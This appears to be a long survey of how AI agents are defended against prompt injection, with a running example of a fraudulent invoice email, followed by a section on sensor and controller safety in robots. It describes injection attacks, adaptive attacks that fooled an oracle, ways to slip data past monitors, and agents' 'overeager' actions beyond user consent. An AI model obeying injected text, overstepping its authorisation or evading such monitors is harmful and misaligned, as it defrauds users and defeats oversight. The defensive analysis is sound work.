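| Paraphrasing | A model rewrites incoming text in neutral language | 41.9% |
| Delimiters | Markers around each text show where it came from | 25.7% |
| Hardened instructions | The prompt repeats after every input that only the user's task counts | 14.3% |

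Both classifiers come from chat moderation, which may explain why they helped so little here. The comparison is rough, since some defences ran on fewer tasks than others. The attacks also didn't adapt to the defences, which makes the two best results less impressive. Nasr and colleagues tested defences similar to the best two, one marking untrusted text and the other repeating the user's instruction after it, and adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

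### Labels that travel with the data

Structural defences limit what untrusted text can influence, whether or not anyone recognises an attack. Narisetty and colleagues connect them to two rules that Kenneth Biba published in 1977: a component that reads data less trusted than itself drops to that data's trust level, and no component may change anything above its own level. Once an agent's model has read a low-trust email, it is therefore no longer allowed to authorise a high-trust action such as a payment.

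Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, turn this into a procedure that fixed code can carry out. Every piece of data has the label T for trusted or U for untrusted. Anything computed from several pieces of data gets their combined label:

label(result) = label(*x*₁) ⊔ label(*x*₂) ⊔ … ⊔ label(*x*ₙ)

The operator ⊔, called a join, gives U if any of the labels is U, and T only if all of them are T. Suppose a clerk asks the agent to pay the latest invoice:

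1. The clerk's request enters the agent's history with the label T.
2. The model asks for the newest email. Only trusted text has influenced this request, so it is also T.
3. The harness gives the email the label U and adds it to the history, which becomes U as well.
4. The model requests a payment to 9026. The harness can't tell which parts of the history shaped the request, so it gives the tool call and all its arguments the label U.
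5. A rule allows payments only if the tool call and all its arguments are T, so the harness refuses.

The harness would also refuse if the invoice were real and the account were 4471. Once the agent has read one email, it can't pay anyone. Labels only get stricter as the work goes on, until the agent can do almost nothing, a problem *Trident* (2026) calls label creep. Biba's scheme lets data regain trust if a trusted channel endorses it, for example when a clerk confirms the payment. But the agent saves the company little work if it needs a clerk for every payment.

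### Separating the planner from the reader

The planner can keep its trust level if it never reads the email. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed using two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes data between them. It stores each result in a variable and shows the privileged model only the variable's name.

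In the invoice example, the controller stores the email as $VAR1. The privileged model asks for the account number in $VAR1, the quarantined model extracts it, and the controller stores it as $VAR2. Willison's one exception to the separation lets the quarantined model sort text into a fixed set of categories, because the controller can verify that the answer is only a category name, such as "invoice" or "complaint". Willison called the whole solution "pretty bad", partly because a single programming mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model would undo the protection.

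It also has a flaw that Willison hadn't noticed. The privileged model can request a payment to $VAR2 without seeing that $VAR2 contains 9026, the account number that the email supplied. The money then goes to the fraudster, even though the email hasn't changed the plan.

Researchers at Google DeepMind identified this flaw in 2025 and designed CaMeL to fix it. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes a short program from the user's request before anything reads the email. For the invoice, it might look like this:

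```
email = get_latest_email()
account = ask_reader("Find the account number", email)
pay(account)
```

A special interpreter runs the program and records that `account` comes from `email`. When the program reaches the payment, a rule can block it or require the clerk's approval, unless the account is already on an approved list.

The program is written before the email enters it, so the email can't add a step. But the agent also can't handle a request like "do whatever the supplier's email asks for", because it can't plan the work without reading the email. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) contrasts this with Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES. The FIDES planner can read a variable, but doing so lowers the planner's trust level and limits what it can do afterwards.

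FIDES has two ways to delay a drop in the planner's trust level. It hides a tool result only if reading it would lower that level, so the planner still sees every trusted result. The planner can also ask an isolated model a question with a fixed answer format. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, which is too little to hold an injected instruction, so a rule can let a payment decision depend on a yes-or-no answer about an email but not on free text from it.

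Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with injections in the data. With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every attack. Without rules on tool calls, some attacks worked, as one would expect from the flaw in Willison's design.

### An account number in Trident

Trident, a design from November 2026, splits the work among three models. The planner chooses actions but never reads untrusted text. The data model reads that text but has no permissions. The policy model writes the task's rules from the user's request and other trusted information before any model reads untrusted text. Fixed code, acting as a reference monitor, checks everything the three models produce.

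Suppose the clerk asks for the latest invoice to be paid and the company has three suppliers on file:

1. The policy model selects a rule that allows one payment of up to $5,000, to an account that comes from the supplier file.
2. The monitor fetches the email, stores it and gives the planner only a handle, which is a name for the stored text.
3. The planner sends the data model a form. It asks whether the email contains an invoice, which supplier on file sent it, and what the amount and account number are.
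4. The data model reads the email, including any injection, and fills in the form. The planner sees only "yes" and the supplier's name. The amount and 9026 stay hidden behind handles with the label "untrusted".
5. The planner looks up the supplier. The trusted record contains 4471, and the monitor puts that number into the payment rule.
6. If the planner requests a payment to 4471, the monitor allows it, with the hidden amount filled in. If the planner requests a payment to the handle that contains 9026, the monitor refuses, because that number came from the email.

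The email can still mislead the data model about which of the three suppliers sent it. The monitor measures this kind of influence in bits. A yes-or-no answer costs 1 bit, and a choice among three suppliers costs log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A separate count covers feedback, such as whether a tool call succeeded. If the administrator limits influence to *β* bits and feedback to *σ* bits, then, with the trusted inputs, the models' randomness and the user's decisions held fixed, untrusted content can produce at most

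2^(*β* + *σ*)

different sequences of visible actions. A computer-checked proof in the language Lean establishes this. With both budgets at zero, the email can't change the agent's visible actions at all.

The limit is loose in practice. On the paper's own benchmark, the median run used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, depending on the model, and 24 bits allows about 17 million sequences. The payee rule matters more for the accounts-payable agent because, if the rule and the supplier file are right, none of those sequences can include a payment to 9026. *Trident* attributes its test results to the hidden text, the rules and the user's review, because the budgets never took effect.

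That benchmark, ReplanInject, has 45 tasks, and in nearly all of them part of the plan depends on untrusted content. In one recorded run, an attacker had added a false account number to a supplier's offer. The planner took the account number from past payments instead and paid the right supplier. Trident paid the right supplier in all three runs, while an undefended agent paid the attacker every time.

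Trident completed between 54% and 74% of tasks under attack, depending on the model. If the user approved every request, attacks succeeded in up to 4.8% of runs, and the strongest adaptive attack raised this to 10.0%. No attack succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, but that assumes the user never misses one. The developers also avoided the latest models, which resist these injections on their own, so the tests show little about how much protection Trident would add to those models.

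CaMeL let no attack through on the same benchmark, but with GPT-4.1 it completed only 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs it blocked an action because the action depended on untrusted data, even though it contained nothing from the attacker. In a company, these false alarms would leave invoices unpaid. FIDES had a similar problem until its developers let it ask the user for approval. With approvals and Claude Sonnet 4.5, FIDES completed 75% of attacked runs, compared with Trident's 64%.

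These defences also depend on tools with clearly separated arguments. Nguyen and colleagues adapted CaMeL's main principle to agents that work through shell commands and found no clear reduction in attacks. They caution that this result may not apply to the full CaMeL system. One plausible reason for the result is that a shell command is a single string of text, with no separate field for a payee that a rule could check.

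### What still gets through

None of these systems determines whether the email is true. Trident blocks 9026 because of where the number came from, and it would block an honest change of bank details for the same reason, so someone still has to call the supplier. The amount is less well protected because it comes from the invoice and isn't in any trusted record. A fraudster could change $1,200 to $4,900 and stay under the $5,000 cap, although the extra money would go to the real supplier.

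False text can also do harm without any tool call. An injection might make the agent report that the supplier has confirmed the new account by phone. If the clerk believes the report and updates the supplier file, the fraudster gets around the payment rule. CaMeL's stated aims exclude preventing such harms, and Trident doesn't stop misleading summaries either.

Information can leak through the agent's decisions. Costa and colleagues also use labels to record who may read each piece of data, so FIDES can stop the agent from emailing the company's bank balance to a supplier. But if the agent pays early whenever the balance exceeds $1 million, a supplier who knows this learns something about the balance from the payment date, even though no message mentions it. FIDES doesn't prevent this. A stricter standard called non-interference would, but Costa and colleagues reject it because the agent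 could take almost no publicly visible action after reading something confidential. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system, one of them by triggering an error.

A false input can cause harm by changing a single decision. If the agent pays overdue invoices immediately, an email that falsely claims to be a final reminder can change one yes-or-no answer and make the agent pay early. That answer carries only one bit of information, and the payment breaks no rule.

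Finally, labels are only as reliable as the first one assigned. That label can be wrong when a clerk pastes an untrusted email into the chat, or when a criminal sends email from a hacked mailbox. Trident trusts the sender's address as the mail server records it, and that address is accurate even when a criminal is using the account. An administrator can also mark a whole source as trusted after an attacker has influenced it. In the recorded run, Trident relied on past payments to find the right account. If a clerk had once paid the fraudster's account, 9026, by mistake, it would appear in that history under the supplier's name. Trident treats records the agent wrote during earlier tasks as untrusted, which guards against the agent's past mistakes but not the clerk's.

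## Checking what the agent does

Checks on inputs let some false information through, so the company also needs to check what the agent does with it. Some systems compare each tool call with fixed rules. Others use a second model to judge the call, and some hold the action until more evidence arrives.

### Rules on tool calls

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a policy that lists the tool calls an agent may make. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments. In simplified form, a policy for paying one invoice might look like this:

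```
allow get_latest_email
allow get_supplier_record
allow send_money when recipient == "4471" and amount <= 5000
```

Suppose the model has read the false notice and requests `send_money(recipient="9026", amount=1200)`. Fixed code then handles the request:

1. It picks out the rules about `send_money` and puts any prohibitions first, so that they take precedence over permissions.
2. It puts the actual arguments into the conditions. The amount is within the limit, but 9026 isn't 4471, so the rule doesn't apply.
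3. No other rule allows the call, so the code blocks it by default.
4. The model receives a message that gives the reason and tells it to continue the user's task with other tools or arguments.

The model can then request a payment to 4471, which the policy allows. A developer can also set Progent to stop the agent or ask the user when it blocks a call.

Since every task needs different permissions, Progent has a language model write the policy from the user's request, before that model reads anything untrusted. The model can also propose changes as the agent learns more, which gives an attacker an opening. Progent therefore compares the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can hold together. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that a policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

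*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. In the tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions.

This protects the company only if the first policy is strict enough. If the clerk writes "pay the latest invoice" without giving an account number, the model might start with a policy that allows payments to any account. After the agent reads the false notice, the model might narrow the policy to allow payments only to account 9026. The new policy allows fewer calls than the old one, so Progent accepts it without human approval. The company can prevent this by writing a permanent rule that forbids payments to accounts outside an approved list. Progent applies such rules first, and the model's policy can't override them.

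With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues set Progent to approve every policy expansion in this test, to imitate a careless user, so the solver prevented nothing. The result mostly shows that the model wrote good policies. The first policy, with no later changes, reduced the rate to 2.5%.

With human review, no attack succeeded, but Shi and colleagues assumed that the reviewer would never allow `send_money` without limiting the recipient and would reject any malicious address. A reviewer who could always recognise a malicious address would have little need for the rest of the system. Like Trident, Progent doesn't stop attacks that stay within the task's permissions or that only change what the agent tells the user.

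### Who writes the rules

A fixed procedure enforces a bad policy as reliably as a good one. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested whether small models can write their own policies. They used 15 open-weight models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters and gave each model every role in the system, from agent to policy writer.

Progent's policies reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 16.7% to about 4.9% (676 of 13,935), but some attacks still succeeded on 14 of the 15 models. The policies were also too strict for some legitimate work, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 59.4% to 43.8%.

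In the Qwen3 family, attack success under Progent rose from 3.0% with the smallest model to 14.2% with the largest. Some of this increase may come from the agent rather than the policy, because the larger models also followed injections more often without a defence. The tests don't show how well today's leading models would write policies. Shi and colleagues tried several hosted models as policy writers, and attack success stayed below 5% with all of them.

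CapLite, the alternative that Xu and colleagues propose, uses fixed code instead of the model to set the policy. The code sorts tools by the verbs in their names and descriptions. It classifies tools with verbs such as "get" and "search" as read-only and tools with verbs such as "send" and "pay" as making changes, and it refuses any tool it can't classify. As in CaMeL, a model plans all the changes before it reads any tool results. Before each change, code checks that the recipient, the amount and similar arguments match values in the user's request.

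No attack succeeded against CapLite in 13,935 runs. When Xu and colleagues removed the check on arguments in a smaller test, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. When they kept that check but let the model add changes after reading tool results, 53 attacks succeeded.

These rules suit a clerk who writes "Pay $1,200 to account 4471". If the clerk writes "pay the latest invoice", CapLite must ask for confirmation even when the agent finds 4471 in the company's own supplier file, because the number comes from a tool result. In the tests nobody answered these confirmation requests, so they counted as failures. CapLite completed 29.0% of tasks under attack, compared with 50.2% for the undefended agent. The small models' poor planning caused most of this gap. CapLite also leaves dates unprotected, so an injection could still change when the supplier gets paid.

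People also write loose rules. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can write rules that let commands run without a permission prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule for shell commands. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed whole programming languages, which is nearly the same thing because a program can run any command.

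### A judge in place of the user

Claude Code originally asked users to approve most commands and file changes. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of these requests, and approving so many led people to stop paying close attention. In auto mode, which the company described in March 2026, a classifier makes these decisions instead. The classifier is a language model judge rather than a rule layer.

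In auto mode, Claude Code lets the agent read files, search, and edit files inside the project, where version control makes changes easy to review, without consulting the classifier. It sends shell commands, web requests and most other actions to the classifier. It also suspends any user rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run, because such a rule would let the riskiest commands bypass the classifier.

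If the accounts-payable agent used the same design, a payment would go through these steps:

1. A probe scans the supplier's email for injected instructions before the agent reads it. If the text looks suspicious, the probe adds a warning but leaves the email in place.
2. The agent requests a payment to 9026 and adds that the finance department has approved the new account.
3. The harness prepares the record for the classifier. It keeps the clerk's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes everything else the agent wrote and all tool results, including the email.
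4. The classifier answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to block if in doubt.
5. If the answer is to block, the classifier receives the same record again and reasons about it before making a final decision.
6. If the final decision is also to block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the clerk has to step in.

The classifier doesn't read what the email or the agent claims, so neither can make it treat the payment as approved by finance. But the supplier's record is also a tool result, so the classifier doesn't have the account number on file, 4471.

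Auto mode needs extra checks when an agent delegates work to another agent, called a subagent. The main agent's instructions appear to the subagent as the user's message, so a classifier that only read the subagent's record would treat them all as authorised by the user. The classifier therefore examines the task before the main agent hands it over, while it can still compare the task with the user's own words. It also checks each of the subagent's actions and reviews the full history at the end, in case an injection took over the subagent partway through. If the final review finds a problem, the harness still passes on the results, with a warning attached. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the Claude Code documentation, notes that releases before 2.1.178 lacked the check before delegation.

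### How well auto mode's judge performs

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real "overeager" actions (in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised) and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| Stage | False alarms on real tool calls | Misses on overeager actions | Misses on synthetic leaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick yes-or-no answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
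| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms because it rechecks every action the first stage blocked. It can't catch dangerous actions that the first stage allowed, and it releases some that the first stage blocked. In this test, it cut false alarms by a factor of about 20 but raised misses on overeager actions by a factor of about 2.5.

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure but also the least certain. It is based on 52 actions, about nine of which were missed, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

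In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes, hasn't clearly agreed to a forced overwrite of the shared history. Approval of one earlier action also doesn't cover every similar one. The accounts-payable agent could run into the same problem if a clerk wrote "sort out the supplier's payment problem", which might cover retrying the payment but probably not changing the bank account. Anthropic tried to fix these errors by changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

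Most newer figures measure different things. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Obvious danger is easier for the classifier to catch than doubtful consent. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test that found a miss rate of 81% on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

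The August article also covers a test by Trajectory Labs, an outside company, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the same models with no permission checks, so the test provides little evidence of how much the classifier adds. The article gives no new miss rate for overeager actions.

Even so, auto mode has spread quickly. By 12 November 2026, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

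### Chrome's critic and origin sets

Google Chrome gives its judge even less information. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes an agent that browses the web for the user and a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, that reviews each action the agent proposes. The critic receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, and decides only whether the action serves the user's goal. If it rejects an action, the agent gets feedback and can make a new plan. After repeated failures, the agent can hand control back to the user.

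Chrome also limits which websites the agent can use. Browsers identify a site by its origin, which is roughly its web address, and normally keep data from different origins apart. An agent that works across many sites could break this separation, for instance by copying a bank balance into a form on a stranger's page. Chrome therefore gives the agent a read-only set and a read-writable set of origins for each task. The agent can read pages from both sets, but can click and type only on pages from the read-writable set. An accounts-payable agent might have a supplier's website in the read-only set and the company's bank in the read-writable one.

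When Parker described the system in December 2025, Chrome had built only a simpler version, which tracked the read-writable set but did not yet apply the planned limit on what the agent could read. A variant of the critic decides whether a new origin is relevant to the task, so a model again helps write a rule that the browser then enforces.

In addition to using the critic, Chrome tries to pause before the agent completes a purchase and either ask for permission or have the user take the last step. It also asks before the agent visits any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, including banking sites. Parker gives no miss rates or false-alarm rates for any of these checks, so we can't compare the critic's accuracy with that of Claude Code's classifier.

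### Holding an action until more is known

A rule or judge that can only allow or refuse must decide as soon as the agent proposes an action. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is often too early, because the first step of an attack can look the same as legitimate work.

In one example, an agent sets up a software project by following a guide from the web. One step is to install a hook, a small script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Many legitimate projects use hooks, so refusing them all would prevent a lot of normal work. But an attacker wrote this guide, and the hook will try to send out the user's private key. A monitor that allows the hook can still block the theft later, but the hook remains in the project.

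KAIROS can also defer the decision. In symbols, the monitor computes

δ(*σ*, *e*) ∈ {release, refuse, defer}

where *σ* is the record of events so far and *e* is the proposed effect. With only the first two answers, a monitor can enforce only rules whose violation is already visible in *σ*. If KAIROS defers the hook, it puts the script into a copy of the project that only the agent can see, and the agent carries on working. When the agent saves its code, the hook runs and tries to send the key. KAIROS refuses to send it, and now has a good reason to discard the hook as well.

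How KAIROS holds an effect depends on what the effect is:

| Effect | Example | How KAIROS handles it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change to a file | Installing a hook | Makes the change in a separate copy |
| Request whose answer the agent doesn't need | Submitting a payment | Holds the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply |
| Request whose answer the agent needs | Fetching a web page | Decides before sending |

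KAIROS keeps the earlier contents of every file it changes, so it can restore them. It can't take back a request after sending it, so it must decide whether to allow a payment before sending it. It also can't erase the agent's context. If it refuses a payment after the agent has received a stand-in reply suggesting that the payment went through, it has to tell the agent that the payment never happened.

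The design treats a held effect and any actions the agent bases on it as a unit. For example, the agent might submit a payment to 9026 and then record it in a file. If KAIROS refuses the payment, it also discards the file change.

Most effects don't need to be delayed. KAIROS refuses an effect if a written rule forbids it. It releases an effect if the values that determine what it does, such as the payee, come from trusted sources and any sensitive data in it is allowed to go to its destination. It defers everything else to an "oracle", which can be a person or a language model. The oracle can't override a refusal. If a model serving as the oracle fails or gives an unreadable answer, KAIROS refuses the effect.

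Waiting helps only if new evidence turns up. The hook's purpose becomes clear when it runs, but holding a payment to 9026 produces no new evidence about who owns the account. The current version must also decide by the end of the task. To get better evidence, the company would need to make a clerk the oracle and have the clerk phone the supplier before then.

KAIROS runs outside a virtual machine that contains the whole agent, so it can examine every file change and network request, including those from shell commands and scripts the agent wrote. If the virtual machine, the host computer and the monitor work correctly, no effect leaves the virtual machine without the monitor's approval, even if the agent is hostile. Hempel and colleagues don't guarantee that the monitor approves the right effects. KAIROS traces data by looking for matching values, so an agent could get a stolen key past the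 check by disguising it.

### What the KAIROS experiments measured

Hempel and colleagues compared several defences on AgentDojo, using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, as both the agent and the oracle.

| Defence | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| KAIROS, refusing everything it would defer | About the same as full KAIROS | 42.7% |
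| KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% |

Progent did much worse here than in Shi and colleagues' tests, which used a different model for the agent and left out two of AgentDojo's injections as unrealistic. These differences may explain part of the gap.

In runs without an attack, KAIROS released 83% of effects without consulting the oracle, and the oracle refused only one of the rest. The version that refused everything uncertain was not measurably safer and completed half as many tasks. This strongly supports sending uncertain actions to a judge instead of refusing them. It doesn't show that waiting helped, because Hempel and colleagues removed the delay and the oracle together and didn't test an oracle that had to decide immediately.

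The benchmarks couldn't have shown much benefit from waiting because, as Hempel and colleagues acknowledge, none of them includes an attack made up of steps that each look legitimate, the kind of attack that motivates the design. The benchmarks also simulate their tools in memory, so the agent ran without the virtual machine, and the monitor received named tool calls instead of raw file changes and network requests. The experiments therefore test KAIROS's policy and oracle better than its ability to hold and undo real effects.

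Delays also reduce how often agents complete longer tasks. On AgentDyn, a benchmark in which the agent has to work out its plan as it goes, KAIROS reduced attack success from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 55.5% to 37.1%. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their success rate, while those that continued past two or more kept 62%. The agent may need the result of a held action for its next step, and a stand-in reply doesn't contain it.

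### How much a judge should see

The oracle in KAIROS reads the untrusted text behind a deferred effect because the text may explain why the agent proposed it, but an attacker can exploit this. On a third benchmark, AutoDojo, another model rewrote each injection over six rounds to get past the defence. These attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time against KAIROS and 52.4% of the time against an undefended agent. Those that succeeded against KAIROS targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle mistook the attacker's instructions in the document for the user's. The attacker could see only whether each attempt had worked, so an attacker who also knew the oracle's instructions would probably do better.

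Claude Code's classifier avoids most of this exposure because it never reads the document. An attacker can still reach it indirectly, but must first manipulate the agent into putting misleading text in a command, such as a comment in a script. Even then, the classifier compares the command with what the user asked for.

A narrower view also gives the checker less evidence. In Anthropic's example, a user asks the agent to cancel a job but doesn't name it, and the agent tries to cancel job "abc123". The classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. A judge that can't see where a payee's account number came from has the same problem.

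Anthropic settled on giving the classifier the agent's tool calls and the user's messages. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because the agent's explanations influenced it. Given only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

The company has since added some context back, mostly facts that ordinary software collects. Claude Code checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether an upload's destination is public or private. Anthropic made these changes after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found attacks that got past the classifier. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version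 caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

The accounts-payable agent could use the same method. The harness could give the judge the supplier's account on file (4471), the requested account (9026), and the fact that 9026 first appeared in yesterday's email. The judge would then have the evidence it needs without reading the email. KAIROS names the file or message a value came from when it queries its oracle, and avoids the word "untrusted" because Hempel and colleagues found that a language model treats that word as a verdict.

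Facts like these are only as reliable as the records they come from, and the judge's own record can lose information. If a clerk tells Claude Code's agent not to do something, the classifier enforces the instruction by rereading it in the conversation before each decision. Anthropic warns that the instruction can disappear when the harness shortens a long conversation, and recommends a fixed rule for anything that needs a hard guarantee. An instruction such as "Never pay a new account until I've phoned the supplier" needs that guarantee.

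## Sensors and actuators in physical machines

Checks in physical machines have to work within a fraction of a second, and they need something safe to do when they refuse a command. A company can hold a suspicious payment until a clerk has phoned the supplier, but a robot moving at 10 m/s keeps rolling even if its software stops issuing commands. Physical checks do have an advantage over checks on office work, because the laws of motion can be used to predict quite accurately where a robot will be a tenth of a second from now, while no such law exists for a supplier's next account number.

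### Comparing a sensor with a prediction

A machine can check a sensor by predicting the next reading from a model and comparing the prediction with the actual reading. Engineers call the difference the residual. If *y*ₜ is the reading at time *t* and *ŷ*ₜ is the prediction, then

*r*ₜ = |*y*ₜ − *ŷ*ₜ|, with an alarm if *r*ₜ > *τ*

where *τ* is a threshold.

Suppose a delivery robot drives towards a wall at 10 m/s and measures the distance ten times a second. If the last reading was 30 m, the model predicts 29 m for the next one, because the robot covers 1 m between readings. With an alarm threshold of 0.5 m, a reading of 29.2 m passes because its residual (the difference from the prediction) is 0.2 m. A reading of 36 m has a residual of 7 m and raises an alarm. A lower threshold would catch smaller faults, but ordinary noise would cause more false alarms.

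This test catches sudden faults more easily than slow ones. If the sensor's error grows by 0.2 m with each reading, the residual never exceeds 0.2 m, but after five seconds the sensor is wrong by 10 m. Summing the signed residuals over many readings would reveal the drift, because ordinary noise mostly cancels out. An alarm also doesn't identify the faulty part. The prediction assumed a speed of 10 m/s, and if that figure came from a broken wheel sensor, the distance reading may be correct.

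### How many corrupted sensors a machine can tolerate

If two distance sensors disagree, the machine knows that something is wrong but not which sensor to believe. With three, it can use the two that agree. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, extended this reasoning to sensors that measure different things. In their model, the machine's state *x*, such as its position and speed, and its sensor readings *y* follow

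*x*ₜ₊₁ = *Ax*ₜ and *y*ₜ = *Cx*ₜ + *e*ₜ

The matrix *A* describes how the state changes, *C* describes what each sensor measures, and *e* is whatever an attacker adds to the readings. The attacker controls the same *q* sensors throughout and can change their readings by any amount.

If an attacker can corrupt up to *q* sensors, the machine can always recover its true state if and only if any two different states would produce different readings, at some point, on more than 2*q* sensors. If two states differ on only 2*q* sensors, the attacker can corrupt half of them to match the wrong state, while the other half still match the true one. Both states are then equally consistent with the readings, each implying *q* corrupted sensors.

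It follows that a machine with *p* sensors can only ever tolerate fewer than *p*/2 corrupted ones. For almost all choices of *A* and *C*, the number it can tolerate is as high as this allows:

*q* = ⌈*p*/2 − 1⌉

That is none with two sensors, one with three or four, and two with five.

"Almost all" is a mathematical statement about matrices, but engineers don't choose sensors at random, so a real machine can be an exception. For example, a robot with one distance sensor and four wheel-speed sensors can miss an error in the distance sensor, even though the formula gives a tolerance of two bad sensors out of five. The wheels turn the same way whether the wall is 12 m or 22 m away, so only the distance sensor distinguishes these states. If it has been 10 m out from the start, every residual is zero.

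The result also assumes an exact model and no noise. *Attack-Resilient H2, H-infinity, and L1 State Estimator* (2018) gives a similar condition for noisy systems, under which an estimator can bound its error but not eliminate it. Computation is also difficult because traditional fault detection uses a separate residual for each way a system can fail. If any nine of 20 sensors might be corrupted, there are 167,960 combinations. Fawzi and colleagues therefore propose a faster method that works under stricter conditions. The limit applies whatever corrupts the sensors, so a common-cause failure, such as ice on most of them, can exceed it.

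### A simple controller behind a complex one

A complex controller can issue a dangerous command even when its sensors are accurate. In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha published a remedy now known as the Simplex architecture. It switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one, so that the system gains the features of the first without losing the safety of the second (summarised in Crenshaw, 2008).

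In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with two programs that sort a list: a fast one that nobody has been able to verify and a slow one that has been verified. The fast program runs behind a verified layer that lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or change them. A single pass through the list then checks whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final answer is always correct.

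A monitor often can't tell whether a command to a motor is correct. It can still predict whether the machine, after following the command, would be in a state from which the simple controller could recover. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) expresses the switching rule as a formula, which in slightly different symbols is

*u* = *u*ᶜ if *F*(*x*, *u*ᶜ) ∈ *S*, and *u* = *u*ᵇ otherwise

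Here *u*ᶜ is the complex controller's command, *u*ᵇ is the backup command, *F* predicts the state one step later, and *S* is the set of states from which recovery is possible.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal controller is complex software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

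For the guarantee to hold, engineers have to verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs on time, and that it works despite the faults it is supposed to handle. The first condition closely resembles Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof. A late braking command may be useless, so timing matters more here than in office work, where a late payment check delays an invoice.

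*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses "run time assurance" for the wider family of mechanisms that alter unsafe commands during operation. These mechanisms don't depend on how the main controller works, and the controller can even be a person. In May 2016, for example, a student pilot passed out in a tight turn and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

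### Enough room to brake

The set *S* has to exclude states from which harm is unavoidable, even if none has occurred yet. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car traveling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall, hasn't hit anything yet, but its brakes can't prevent a crash.

For the delivery robot, let *v* be its speed, *t* the time before the brakes act, *a* the braking deceleration and *d* the distance to the obstacle. The robot may continue only if

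*v·t* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*

A robot moving at 10 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.2 s and braking at 5 m/s², travels 2 m before the brakes act and another 10 m before it stops, so it needs 12 m of clear space ahead. At 15 m/s it would need 25.5 m. The reaction time has to include the wait until the next check, because the robot keeps moving between checks.

The calculation is correct, but the guarantee fails if the distance sensor is wrong. If the sensor reads 10 m too far, the monitor starts braking at a reading of 12 m, when the wall is really 2 m away. The robot covers those 2 m before the brakes act and hits the wall at full speed. Even an error of 1 m leads to a collision at about 3.2 m/s.

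If engineers know that the error can't exceed *ε*, they can add *ε* to the left side of the rule. With a possible error of 1 m, the robot would brake at a reading of 13 m. The action check therefore depends on the sensor check to justify that error bound. The sensor check also depends on the actuators. Once the robot is supposed to be braking, the model predicts a slower approach to the wall, so if the brakes don't work, the distance residual grows even though the distance sensor is fine.

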